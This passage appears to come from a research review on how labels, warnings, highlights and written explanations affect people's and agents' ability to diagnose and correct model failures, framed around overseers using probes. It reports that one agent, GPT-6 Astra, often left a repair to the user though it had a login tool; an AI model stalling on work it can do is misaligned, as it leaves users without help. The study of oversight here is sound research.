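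Error feedback worked mainly when the failure produced a visible error. On a set of reading questions, it repaired 76.9 percent of Qwen's failures that showed an error and 1.3 percent of those that didn't. Almost all of these repairs fixed the format of the answer. But on programming tasks, the agent saw an error in 70 to 76 percent of runs and fixed at most 2 percent of them. Jin and colleagues explain that the test results were too coarse to point to a fix. The agent needed more information than an accurate label saying that the program had failed its tests.

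### Telling an agent what went wrong

Giving different information about the same failure is a more direct way to compare diagnoses. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, did this with agents that use outside tools. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to such tools. They made a tool call fail in 168 scenarios and let five OpenAI models continue from the same point with different error messages. One message was a generic "Operation failed," another stated the cause, and the rest stated the cause and added a next step that could be right or wrong. The agents could only call the tools provided.

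When the mistake was in the agent's own call, such as a missing field, the message made almost no difference. The agent could already see what it had sent. The message mattered when the cause lay elsewhere:

- If the login had expired, agents recovered in 61 percent of runs with the generic notice and 82 percent when they knew the cause. Adding the right next step brought this only to 84 percent.
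- If the agent lacked a permission, it never recovered with either the generic notice or the cause. Recovery rose to 28 percent with "Please re-authorize to continue" and to 53 percent when the message named the login tool.
- If the agent had reached a rate limit, a cap on how often it may use a tool, stating the cause *reduced* recovery from 59 to 5 percent. Naming the exact call to repeat raised it to 88 percent.

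Agents that knew only that the operation had failed often repeated the call, which succeeded immediately. Agents that knew about the rate limit usually stopped. With a real limit, stopping could be the better choice. The result still shows that a true statement of the cause can lead to a worse outcome than no diagnosis, because of how the recipient responds to it.

Suggesting a next step that the agent couldn't take also hurt recovery. When the message about an expired login included an instruction to run a terminal command, average recovery fell from 82 to 45 percent. For GPT-6 Astra, the largest of the newest models in the test, it fell from 75 to 6 percent. Astra had a tool for logging in again, but it often left the repair to the user. Deleting the instruction before the agents read the message brought average recovery back to 82 percent. Xu and Wu found that such advice is common in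 real error messages, because developers wrote them for people who can open a terminal or change a setting.

*Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) compared giving an agent a specific fact with giving it general advice. The agent, a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, played games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the player has to discover the rules. The researchers returned to points where the agent had misread evidence it already had, and added either a computed note stating the fact it had missed or five sentences advising it to check. The agent's next step matched a successful reference play in 54 of 80 replies with the note and in 18 of 80 with the advice. The advice did no better than no help.

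Improving the next step didn't noticeably improve the game as a whole. The researchers compared 975 full games played with a broader package that included such notes to 975 played without it. The mean score was 19.19 with the package and 18.84 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

To test fixes more carefully, the researchers restored failed games to a chosen point and let the agent continue many times. Without a fix, the agent completed the level in 19 of 40 attempts, so a worthless fix tried once from one of these points would have seemed to work almost half the time. In one game, pointing out a colour the agent had overlooked raised completions from 9 of 20 to 17 of 20, but the researchers had got the idea for the fix from that same game. In three other games, the same kind of cue left completions at 14 of 30.

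Aioanei and colleagues also tried retraining. They had noticed that the agent rarely tested its theories about a game's rules, so they fine-tuned the model on 736 rewritten replies that included such tests. Among replies that defined a rule, the share that checked it against the record of the game rose from 18 to 82 percent. However, in one pass through 30 new games, the number of completed levels fell from 141 to 55. The retrained model's replies were more than three times as long and the games had a time limit, which may explain part of the decline. Every training example contained a check, so none showed the model when a check isn't worth the time.

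## Experiments that gave people labels and warnings

Learning of a rate limit made agents give up too early, and people may also react to a diagnosis in ways its content doesn't justify. A label could give an overseer a false sense of understanding. It could also save effort by showing the overseer where to look, even if it explains nothing.

### What a name adds

Giffin and colleagues tested whether naming a tendency makes an explanation more satisfying even when the name adds no information. In one of their stories, Randy takes an expensive painting from his office because a co-worker jokingly told him to. Half of the readers learned that Randy had "Depathapy", a tendency to imitate people and obey commands. The other half read about the same tendency without the invented name. Each of the 160 readers saw one of four such stories and rated the explanation from 1 to 7. The average rating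 was 4.40 with the name and 3.40 without it.

Nobody had heard of Depathapy, so the name carried no information. Yet readers who saw it agreed more strongly that everyone with the tendency shared a common cause, and they blamed the person less. In a second experiment, with 160 new readers, both versions described the tendency as a "condition". The name still helped, with ratings of 4.39 against 3.58. In a third experiment of the same size, both versions said that the condition *causes* the tendency, and the name no longer made a significant difference. Giffin and colleagues conclude that a name makes people infer a hidden cause, so it adds little once the explanation asserts that there is one. (The paper's table gives averages of 4.08 and 3.74 for the third experiment, but its statistical tests imply about 4.3 without the name. The 3.74 is probably a misprint.)

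Aslanov, Sudorgina and Kotov (2022), in a paper also titled *The Explanatory Effect of a Label*, repeated the first experiment in Russian with 314 people. The name again made the explanation more satisfying (4.97 against 4.32), but it didn't increase belief in a common cause, which counts against the idea of a hidden cause. They suggest instead that a medical-sounding name leads people to think of the behaviour as an illness. In a follow-up, 133 students wrote down what they remembered of a story a week after reading it. Only 5 of the 68 who had seen "Depathapy" recalled the word, but 72 percent of the 68 described the behaviour as an illness, compared with 25 percent of those who had never seen the name.

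The name also affected which treatments people expected to work. In the Russian replication, it raised the rating for medication from 4.47 to 5.00, although the stories didn't mention treatment. Giffin and colleagues found no such difference in their first experiment, but in their second, the name raised expectations of both medication and psychotherapy. A label borrowed from human psychology might have a similar effect on an overseer. If "deceptive" makes the overseer think of a dishonest person, retraining the refund agent could seem like the natural remedy even when the prompt caused the problem.

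Irrelevant technical detail can work as a placebo explanation, which satisfies people without explaining the event. Giffin and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which Weisberg and colleagues added a remark about frontal lobe circuitry to a circular explanation of a psychological effect. Laypeople found the longer version more satisfying, but experts did not.

Expertise doesn't always remove the appeal of a name. *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?*, by Hemmatian, Chan and Sloman, reports four experiments on circular diagnoses with 1,054 people. In one story, a psychiatrist asks two colleagues why a patient has unfounded worries about parasites, and one replies, "Because he has perreptophobia." Some readers learned that mental health experts generally used this name, and others that the two colleagues had made it up. Both versions said nothing else was known about the condition. Readers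 thought the established name answered the question better.

In another experiment, some readers were told that a patient's symptoms occurred together by accident. An established label still seemed more explanatory to them, and it increased their belief in a common cause, even though the story had ruled one out. Mental health professionals generally rated uninformative labels as bad explanations, but they too preferred established ones. Unlike laypeople, they lost this preference when the order of the questions drew attention to the comparison. "Hallucination" is an established label for a language model's false statements, so it might seem to explain them better than a newly coined word, even if nobody knows their cause.

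These experiments measured satisfaction and belief. No participant had to treat a patient, and someone who finds an empty label satisfying might still choose the right treatment. Testing whether labels lead to worse corrections requires studies in which people have something to fix.

### Correcting translations with the errors marked

Professional translators often correct machine translations, a job called post-editing. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested whether highlighting likely errors helps them. Twenty-four translators corrected the same medical abstracts and social media posts, half of them in Italian and half in Dutch. In each language, three translators worked without highlights and three with each of the following:

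- Highlights from human editors, marking passages that at least two of three other translators had changed.
- Highlights from xCOMET-XXL, an error detector trained on human annotations.
- Highlights from the translation model's own uncertainty. The researchers ran the model ten times with random parts switched off and marked words whose probability varied a lot.

The uncertainty highlights most resemble a probe's warning because they come from the model's own computation, although they don't require a trained classifier. All the highlights distinguished minor from major errors, but none showed an error's type or cause.

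To measure thoroughness, the researchers planted 13 serious errors, such as a swapped number or a missing "no". Other professionals then counted the errors left in a sample of the finished translations. The table gives the averages. Where they differ by language, the Italian figure comes before the Dutch one.

| Highlights | Share of text changed | Planted errors fixed | Major errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
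| None | 5% / 14% | 44% | 19 / 24 |
| Human editors | 12% / 10% | 63% | 6 / 32 |
| Trained detector | 16% / 9% | 60% | 28 / 30 |
| Model uncertainty | 13% / 11% | 60% | 42 / 18 |

Before editing, the sample had 55 major errors in Italian and 39 in Dutch.

No type of highlight made translators consistently faster, and speed depended more on the individual translator than on the type of highlight. Two thirds of the translators given highlights worked more slowly on medical texts than they did later without highlights, and the same share worked faster on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that a highlighted medical term may prompt a translator to check its meaning, while style problems are quick to fix. The comparison is rough because the later texts were different and included only two medical documents.

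The highlights did identify real problems. Translators were at least twice as likely to change highlighted text as other text. The highlights themselves may have prompted some of these changes, so the researchers also looked at edits by translators who worked without highlights. These translators were 1.8 to 6 times as likely to change the passages that the highlights would have marked, compared with about 1.2 times for randomly chosen words.

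The planted errors provide the best evidence that highlights improve corrections, since all three groups with highlights fixed at least 16 percentage points more of them than the group without. But the highlights may not have helped by pointing at the errors. The uncertainty highlights covered every planted error and the other two types covered less than two thirds, yet the three groups fixed almost the same share. Highlights may have made translators more careful in general, or the groups may have differed in skill. One planted error removed the "no" from "no significant differences" in a medical abstract. Three of the six translators without highlights fixed it, compared with only two of the six who saw it marked by the uncertainty highlights.

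Highlights also didn't consistently reduce the major errors left at the end. Italian translators with uncertainty highlights left more than twice as many as those without highlights, while Dutch translators with the same type of highlight left fewer. With three people in each group, one unusually careful or careless translator could have produced such a difference. The study doesn't establish that highlights misled translators, even though the Italian groups with highlights made more than twice as many changes.

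Most translators thought the highlights hadn't influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Some ignored the highlights and checked every sentence. A professional who is responsible for the whole text has to read it anyway, so warnings can't save much reading. They could save more for a content reviewer who has time to open only a few of the conversations in a queue.

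### What a highlight predicts

A highlight's usefulness also depends on what it predicts. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 30 programmers who corrected code written by Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. Some highlights marked the words to which Codex had given the lowest probability, and others marked the words a programmer would most likely need to change. Highlighting the likely changes made programmers faster and their edits more targeted, while highlighting the low-probability words was no better than having no highlights.

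A low probability often means only that the model had many acceptable choices. In the researchers' example, the highlight for low probability falls on a function name that could reasonably have been different. The highlight for likely edits falls on a "1" that should be "−1".

The successful highlights relied on data that an ordinary coding tool would lack. For each task, Vasconcelos and colleagues had asked six other programmers to correct the same code, and calculated the chance of an edit from what they changed. The researchers suggest that a general tool could learn from records of how programmers edit suggested code.

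Sarti and colleagues' human-derived highlights also came from earlier edits to the same text, but they didn't reliably speed up translators. The type of work may explain the difference, since the programmers had to fix definite bugs in short programs, whereas translators disagree about which changes are necessary. Highlights can save effort, as they did for the programmers, but perhaps only when people readily recognize the error once they look in the right place. The programmers still asked for explanations of the highlights to help them diagnose the bugs.

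### Warnings and the decision to check

An overseer who can't repair an answer can still check it, reject it or pass it on. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding whether to agree. One group saw no information about the model's uncertainty. The others saw it as a score for the whole answer, as a score for each reasoning step, or as shading on individual words.

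None of the warnings improved accuracy, which ranged from 62 to 66 percent across the four groups. The shaded words increased agreement with the model from 67 to 73 percent, and the study found no evidence that the increase was limited to correct answers. People who saw scores for each step searched the web on 25 percent of questions, compared with 34 percent in the group without warnings. They were also less confident in their own answers.

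Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores for each step were clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside sources. If so, people checked less without a measurable loss of accuracy, but they didn't save a significant amount of time. The scores came with a diagram of arguments for and against the answer, which may itself have discouraged checking. The researchers deliberately didn't select for good uncertainty estimates, and language models are often overconfident when they are wrong. The results show how people may respond to typical warnings, but a well-calibrated probe might do better.

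In *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), Ki, Duh and Carpuat compared error labels with other information for the same decision. They asked 73 English speakers with little Spanish whether a Spanish translation of COVID-19 guidance was safe to share with a neighbour or needed review by a bilingual person. Participants first decided without help and then decided again with one of four aids:

| Aid | Correct decisions | Right decisions changed to wrong |
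|---|---|---|
| Errors highlighted as minor, major or critical | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| Short written assessment by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Translation back into English | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Questions answered from the original and the translation | 76.5% | 7.8% |

The highlights were the only aid that didn't significantly improve decisions. They came from the same detector that Sarti and colleagues used, but they marked Spanish words, which the participants couldn't read. A label such as "critical" could have been enough for people to choose between sharing and review if it was accurate and they trusted it. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of giving people a label from the effect of the detector's mistakes.

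The two most successful aids let people compare the English original with an English version of the translation, so they could check the evidence themselves. The written assessments gave people a judgement and led them to change more right decisions to wrong ones than any other aid did. Yet participants rated the assessments as helpful as the question table, at 4.39 out of 5. Conversely, the highlights in Sarti and colleagues' study may have helped translators fix the planted errors, but most translators saw no benefit. Asking overseers whether a diagnosis helped is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their corrections.

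### The closest comparison between a label and a cause

None of these experiments gave one group a failure label and another a causal account, then asked both for the same correction. None showed people a probe's score either. The closest is *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026), which asked 10 software developers and 10 people in non-technical roles to propose fixes for a GPT-4 coding agent's failures. Each person saw one failure as a raw log, another as a log with an explanation from a general-purpose chatbot, and a third with a structured report. The report gave the failure's category, an account of its cause, a diagram of the agent's steps and recommended fixes.

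Two reviewers rated the proposed fixes from 1 to 5. The developers' fixes averaged 2.6 with the log, 3.4 with the chatbot's explanation and 4.3 with the report. The other participants' fixes averaged 1.4, 2.8 and 3.8. People also identified the cause more accurately with the report, and developers took 3 minutes to understand a failure with it, compared with 8.4 minutes with the log.

These large differences don't show which part of the report helped. The reviewers noted that the recommendations directly improved the proposals, so participants may have copied the suggested fixes. The diagram may have helped too. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered questions about coding agents' errors and their causes more accurately and quickly with a visual display of the agents' steps than with ordinary logs. Joshi's study also measured only whether the proposed fixes convinced reviewers,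 not whether they worked.

A version of Joshi's report with only the category might have worked well for some failures. Of the 32 failures in Joshi's collection, 18 were labeled "exceeded iteration limit without progress". Joshi had set some of the limits as low as a single iteration, so this label gives a developer a possible cause to test by raising the limit. Another nine failures were labeled "misunderstood problem requirements". A developer given that label would still need to find out whether the instructions were unclear or the model had misread clear ones.

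## Experiments that gave people attributions and written reasons

Joshi's participants saw several kinds of information together. Other experiments have tested two kinds of explanation more or less on their own: attributions, usually shown as highlighting on a text or image, and written reasons for a model's answer. Most asked people only to accept or reject an answer. A few asked them to work out what was wrong with the model, which is closer to what a developer needs to know before retraining it.

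### Making and reading a heatmap

A heatmap shades each part of an input according to its attribution score. With a simple model, the scores can come directly from the model's weights. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) used a linear classifier to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The classifier gives every word a positive or negative weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. For the heatmap, Lai and Tan shaded the ten words with the largest absolute weights, using the darkest shade for the heaviest words.

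A neural network has no single weight for each word, so researchers have to estimate each word's score. LIME, a popular method, deletes random words from the text, records how the prediction changes, and fits a linear model to the changes. Wei and colleagues' method for written reasoning works similarly. For images, saliency maps show each pixel's score as shading.

The overseer has to compare the shaded parts with the parts that should matter. If a model labels a photo "gila woodpecker" and the shading covers the cactus under the bird, the model may fail on a woodpecker in a tree. An overseer can spot this only if they know which features should identify the bird.

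### Real and random highlights

Lai and Tan chose a task that people are very bad at, telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They used 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fakes by paid writers. The classifier correctly labeled about 87 percent of the reviews it had not seen in training, while people without help were right 51.1 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. Eighty people received each kind of help, and each person judged 20 reviews.

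| Help | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Classifier's verdict | 61.9% |
| Verdict and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Verdict and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Verdict and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

When participants saw the heatmap without the verdict, their accuracy rose only slightly, and that gain may have depended on the practice reviews. One participant had noticed many uses of "my" and "I" in a fake practice review and looked for the same pattern afterwards.

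Another group saw the verdict with randomly chosen words highlighted. Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the data to estimate how much each explanation improved accuracy beyond the verdict alone. The real heatmap raised accuracy by 0.10 (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.13) and the random one by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10). The random highlighting produced roughly two thirds of the benefit even though it carried no information about the classifier.

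This is probably because highlighting of any kind made people more willing to follow the classifier's verdict. They followed it 78.7 percent of the time with the real heatmap and 73.4 percent with the random one. Someone who followed an 87 percent accurate classifier 78.7 percent of the time, with no sense of when it was wrong, would be right about 71 percent of the time (0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13). Participants with the real heatmap were right 72.5 percent of the time, so very little of their accuracy came from telling good verdicts from bad ones. Lai and Tan point out that real highlights increased agreement significantly more than random ones, so the choice of highlighted words had some effect. But sensible-looking words may be more persuasive whether or not the verdict is right.

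Agreeing with the AI more often was a good policy in this task. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that many studies gave people advice from an AI that was more accurate than they were, so they could improve just by always following it. In Lai and Tan's experiment, always following the AI would have scored 87 percent, better than any group did. An overseer who mostly sees answers that a probe has flagged may be in the opposite position. If most of those answers are wrong, highlighting that encourages the overseer to agree with them will let more errors through.

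Showing people an accuracy figure can also make them agree with a classifier more than the figure justifies. Lai and Tan told some participants that the classifier was about 50 percent accurate, which would be no better than guessing between two options. These participants still followed it more often than people who saw no accuracy figure. The effect largely disappeared when the statement added that the classifier was correct "5 out of 10 times". A probe's score might also need to be restated as a frequency, even if it is well calibrated.

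### A task that people can already do

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help when the AI is only about as accurate as the person. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions.

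Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. For the reviews, some people also saw the words that LIME identified as supporting the AI's answer, and others saw the words supporting each possible answer. Another group saw phrases that one of the researchers had selected by hand, to test whether better explanations would help more. No automatic method gave reasonable explanations for the logic questions, so the researchers used arguments of up to two sentences, based on a preparation book.

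No explanation did significantly better than the confidence score alone. On beer reviews, people without help were right 82 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 89 percent with the AI's answer and confidence, and was 88 percent with highlights for the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues' estimates for the two kinds of review range from −0.02 to 0.01, including those for the hand-picked phrases.

These averages are small because they combine larger effects in opposite directions. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, the explanations helped even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes there were obvious, so people learned to rely on it less. Highlights for both answers made people less likely to agree with the AI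 when its confidence was low. Overall accuracy didn't improve, perhaps because someone who rejects the AI's answer has to find the right one without help.

Guo and colleagues attribute the contrast with the hotel reviews to how well people already did without explanations. In the hotel task, people's unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the value that an ideal reasoner could get from the text, which left plenty of room for improvement. In the sentiment tasks, most of the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own decisions didn't already reflect. They argue that a calculation like theirs, made beforehand, would have predicted the disappointing result.

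The comparison groups also differed. Bansal and colleagues' participants always knew how confident the AI was, whereas Lai and Tan's main comparison group saw only its verdict. Adding one sentence about the classifier's accuracy to the verdict helped at least as much as adding a heatmap, so the heatmap may have seemed more useful partly because participants lacked simpler information. An overseer with a calibrated probe already has a confidence score, so Bansal and colleagues' results are probably the better guide to what highlights would add.

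### Results from many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people performed 0.64 standard deviations better with the AI than without it, but the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison.

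Who was better at the task mattered much more. When people were more accurate than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by an average of 0.54. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people classified 81 percent of bird photos correctly, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. When the task was detecting fake hotel reviews, people given the same kind of AI advice were right 69 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the AI alone. The researchers hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, an overseer's knowledge of the subject may matter more than the form of the diagnosis.

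The pooled result on explanations compares experiments that differed in many other ways, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that assigns explanations at random. It may also reflect how little chance participants had to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned whether they had been right. When participants had explanations but no such feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although that estimate rests on 24 results and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

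None of the experiments varied the feedback, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. A person and an AI working together can also outperform either one alone even when the explanation didn't help. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every review whether they were right, and the groups with explanations outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but so did the group that saw only the AI's confidence. Still, it's plausible that people need feedback to make sense of explanations, and that could be a problem for oversight. A reviewer who rejects a flagged answer may never find out whether it was wrong, and so can't learn which highlighting patterns go with errors.

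### Looking for the bug

Developers often have to find out what a model has learned by mistake before they can correct it. One common bug is reliance on a spurious cue, something like the cactus that accompanied the right answer in the training data but wasn't a reason for it. Most of the research on whether attributions reveal such bugs dates from 2020 to 2022 and concerns image classifiers or small language models.

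In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted artificial cues in training data and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They then tested three kinds of explanation: attributions for parts of the input, scores for human-defined concepts, and rankings of the most influential training examples. All three were ineffective at detecting this reliance when the user didn't know which cue to look for, especially for cues that were hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions could also point to a cue that the model did not use, which might lead a developer to retrain the model unnecessarily.

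*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on their ability to detect unknown cues and concludes, more hopefully, that some may be effective. But such a score measures what the explanations could reveal, and a developer would still have to notice it. Whether an explanation helps may also depend on the bug. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) separates faults in the training data, in the model and in the inputs it receives in use, and examines which explanations suit each.

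Even a good explanation helps only if the developer inspects the right prediction. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that experimenters often use knowledge of where the errors are to choose the examples participants see. A real developer has thousands of predictions, most of them correct, and time to inspect only a few, so these experiments may overstate how useful explanations would be in practice. A probe could help by flagging which predictions to inspect.

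Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, used a more realistic problem. In 18 sessions, they watched machine learning practitioners examine an image classifier with an interactive tool. The tool offered heatmaps of single images, summaries of what the model relied on across many images, and searches for particular patterns. For example, a practitioner could compare how often the model was right when it relied on a cactus in the image and when it relied on the bird's breast.

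Two thirds of the 18 practitioners identified bugs. Others sometimes misread the explanations and chose the wrong bug because it matched their expectations. All of them used the tool, so the sessions don't show how many would have found the bugs without it. Some practitioners described possible fixes, but Balayn and colleagues left testing them to future work.

In interviews before the sessions, a few practitioners said they wanted to change an image, for instance by removing the cactus, and see whether the prediction changed. This counterfactual test would provide much stronger evidence of a cause than a heatmap does. The tool could only approximate it using text descriptions, because editing the images was too complex.

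*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) examined debugging with explanations that trace a prediction back to influential training examples. Developers wanted to see several cases in which the model made a similar mistake, because one case didn't tell them enough to find a fix. Developers could use a probe's failure labels to collect such cases, provided the cases share a cause.

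Some earlier systems used people's feedback on explanations to correct the model. The survey *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021) covers text models whose users respond to an explanation by, for example, marking words or correcting a label. Developers can then use this feedback to adjust the model's parameters, improve its data or influence its training. Some of the experiments simulated the users, so they tested whether good feedback improves a model but not whether people can provide it.

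### Written reasons for an answer

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary prose, which is easier to read than a heatmap. Many also write a reasoning trace, a long working text, before they answer. A model's answer doesn't always follow from its trace, though people tend to read the trace as a record of how the model reached the answer. A company may show users the trace, a summary of it, or an argument that a model wrote after the answer.

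*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared these options using questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only arguments for the answer, and another saw arguments for and against it.

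| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Arguments in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It would be 50 percent for someone who accepted answers at random.

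Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. The group with no explanation had the highest false trust. People who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than that group and no more wrong ones, and their overall accuracy of 60.4 percent matched the two-sided group's. Arguments in favour of the answer were the only explanations that led people to accept more wrong answers than they did with no explanation, and the difference was less than four points.

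Two-sided arguments had the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, seven points below the group with no explanation. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Other evidence on showing both sides is mixed. Bansal and colleagues' highlights for both answers also made people more sceptical of an unsure AI, but neither those highlights nor Villavicencio and colleagues' diagrams of opposing arguments improved overall accuracy. The argument against an answer might also help an overseer who has to correct it, because it can identify a particular step to fix. Palod and colleagues asked people only to judge the answers, so their study didn't test this.

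As in Ki and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped them judge correctly. Participants said that the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83 percent of cases, even though a different model had written the arguments afterwards. They said the same of the full trace, which the answering model had produced, in 56.5 percent of cases. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of the answers and judged 55.8 percent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6 percent and judged 66.7 percent correctly. Some people may have accepted an answer first and then called its trace helpful.

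Palod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), in which explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers to general knowledge questions. People relied less on the wrong answers when the explanations included sources or were inconsistent. Readers can check a source outside the model's account, and they can recognize an inconsistency as a sign of trouble without knowing the answer.

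### Layouts that make reasoning easier to check

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 undergraduates worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, which the students were able to check. A typical problem is to find the area of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. Each student judged ten solutions and had to say where any error was. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, such as a wrong operation or a missing step.

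Each group saw the same reasoning in a different form: plain text, text with highlights and navigation buttons, code-like instructions, or a graph with arrows connecting the quantities.

| Display | Correct judgements | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
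| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The share of correct judgements is hard to interpret, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90 percent. The interactive displays could have raised scores partly by making students more suspicious. Finding the faulty step is a better measure, since suspicion alone doesn't reveal where the error is, and all three interactive displays did significantly better than plain text on it. The differences in time between plain text and each of the other displays were not significant. (The paper prints the same overall test statistic for judgements, location and time, so at least some of those values are probably mistakes.)

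The reasoning was the same, so the improvement came from the presentation. All three interactive displays kept the problem next to the solution, listed its key numbers, and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared. These features make it easier to notice, for instance, that a step uses the wrong number from the problem. The displays also had buttons for moving through the steps, and two of them showed only one step at a time. The code-like display didn't, yet it worked about as well, so showing one step at a time was probably not essential. Zhou and colleagues didn't test the features separately, and students' ratings of them can't show which ones mattered.

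These results fit an argument by Fok and Weld (2024), which Zhou and colleagues cite, that explanations are useful only when they let people verify an answer. Guo and colleagues disagree, arguing that information can help people use what they already know better even if it doesn't verify any particular answer, for example by showing that a model is unreliable. Lai and Tan's statement about accuracy supports Guo and colleagues. It was the same for every review, so it couldn't verify the verdict on any one of them, but it raised participants' accuracy by nearly 13 points over the verdict alone.

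An overseer who wants to roll back a solution has to find the faulty step. The students in Zhou and colleagues' study looked for it in solutions of only four to seven steps, with arithmetic they already knew. That was much easier than the task Subhnil and colleagues used their probes for. A graph of forty steps could be much harder to read, and Zhou and colleagues list visual complexity among the drawbacks of graphs.

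## Studies that gave mechanistic accounts to people or AI auditors

Zhou and colleagues' students could find an error by reading because the text included the faulty step. When a model's text doesn't show what went wrong, a developer may want to look at the model's internal features. Researchers have shown such features to people in only a few small studies, but they have run much larger tests with AI auditors, agents that investigate another model. The same agent can take a test again without remembering the answer, so one study can compare many tools.

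### Correcting an image model by hand

Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, asked eight machine learning researchers and engineers to debug CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions. In the first task, text on an image misled CLIP into labelling a picture of a banana "zebra". In the second, a larger version of CLIP predicted lower-status jobs when the person in the picture was a woman instead of a man.

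Participants knew the right label for every image. At first they could only look at a table of attributions, which ranked sparse autoencoder features by their contribution to the prediction. The table included a short description of each feature and images that activated it strongly. Participants then got a slider for each feature. Setting the slider to m changed the feature's activation from a to a(1 + m), so −1 switched the feature off and 1 doubled it. They could rerun the model and see the new prediction immediately.

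All eight participants corrected the predictions in both tasks, for a total of 16 successes. In 13 of these, the participant had recognized the failure and identified the feature behind it. In the other three, one participant never realized that text was the problem and found a fix on the fourth try by moving sliders. Another recognized the text problem but didn't identify the feature that responded to text, and got the right answers by turning up features for bananas and cities. A third recognized the gender bias but didn't identify the feature behind it.

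People therefore don't always need to understand a failure before correcting it. Trial and error can be enough when they know the right answer, see the effect of each change immediately, and have only one output to fix. But a correction found this way may not work on other images. Turning up the banana feature gives the right answer for a banana but leaves CLIP just as easily misled by text on other objects. Switching off the text feature is more promising, although nobody tested it on other images. Three participants pointed out that correcting single predictions doesn't show that a fix will generalize. Another wanted a score for how each change affected the model overall.

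The study can't show how much the sliders or the feature descriptions helped. Everyone succeeded, and the text and the person's gender were obvious, so participants could often guess the cause from the image. They had no way to attempt a correction with attributions alone, and no comparison group had sliders without descriptions. The average number of tries fell from 2.1 in the first task to 1.5 in the second, but everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice or an easier second task could explain the improvement.

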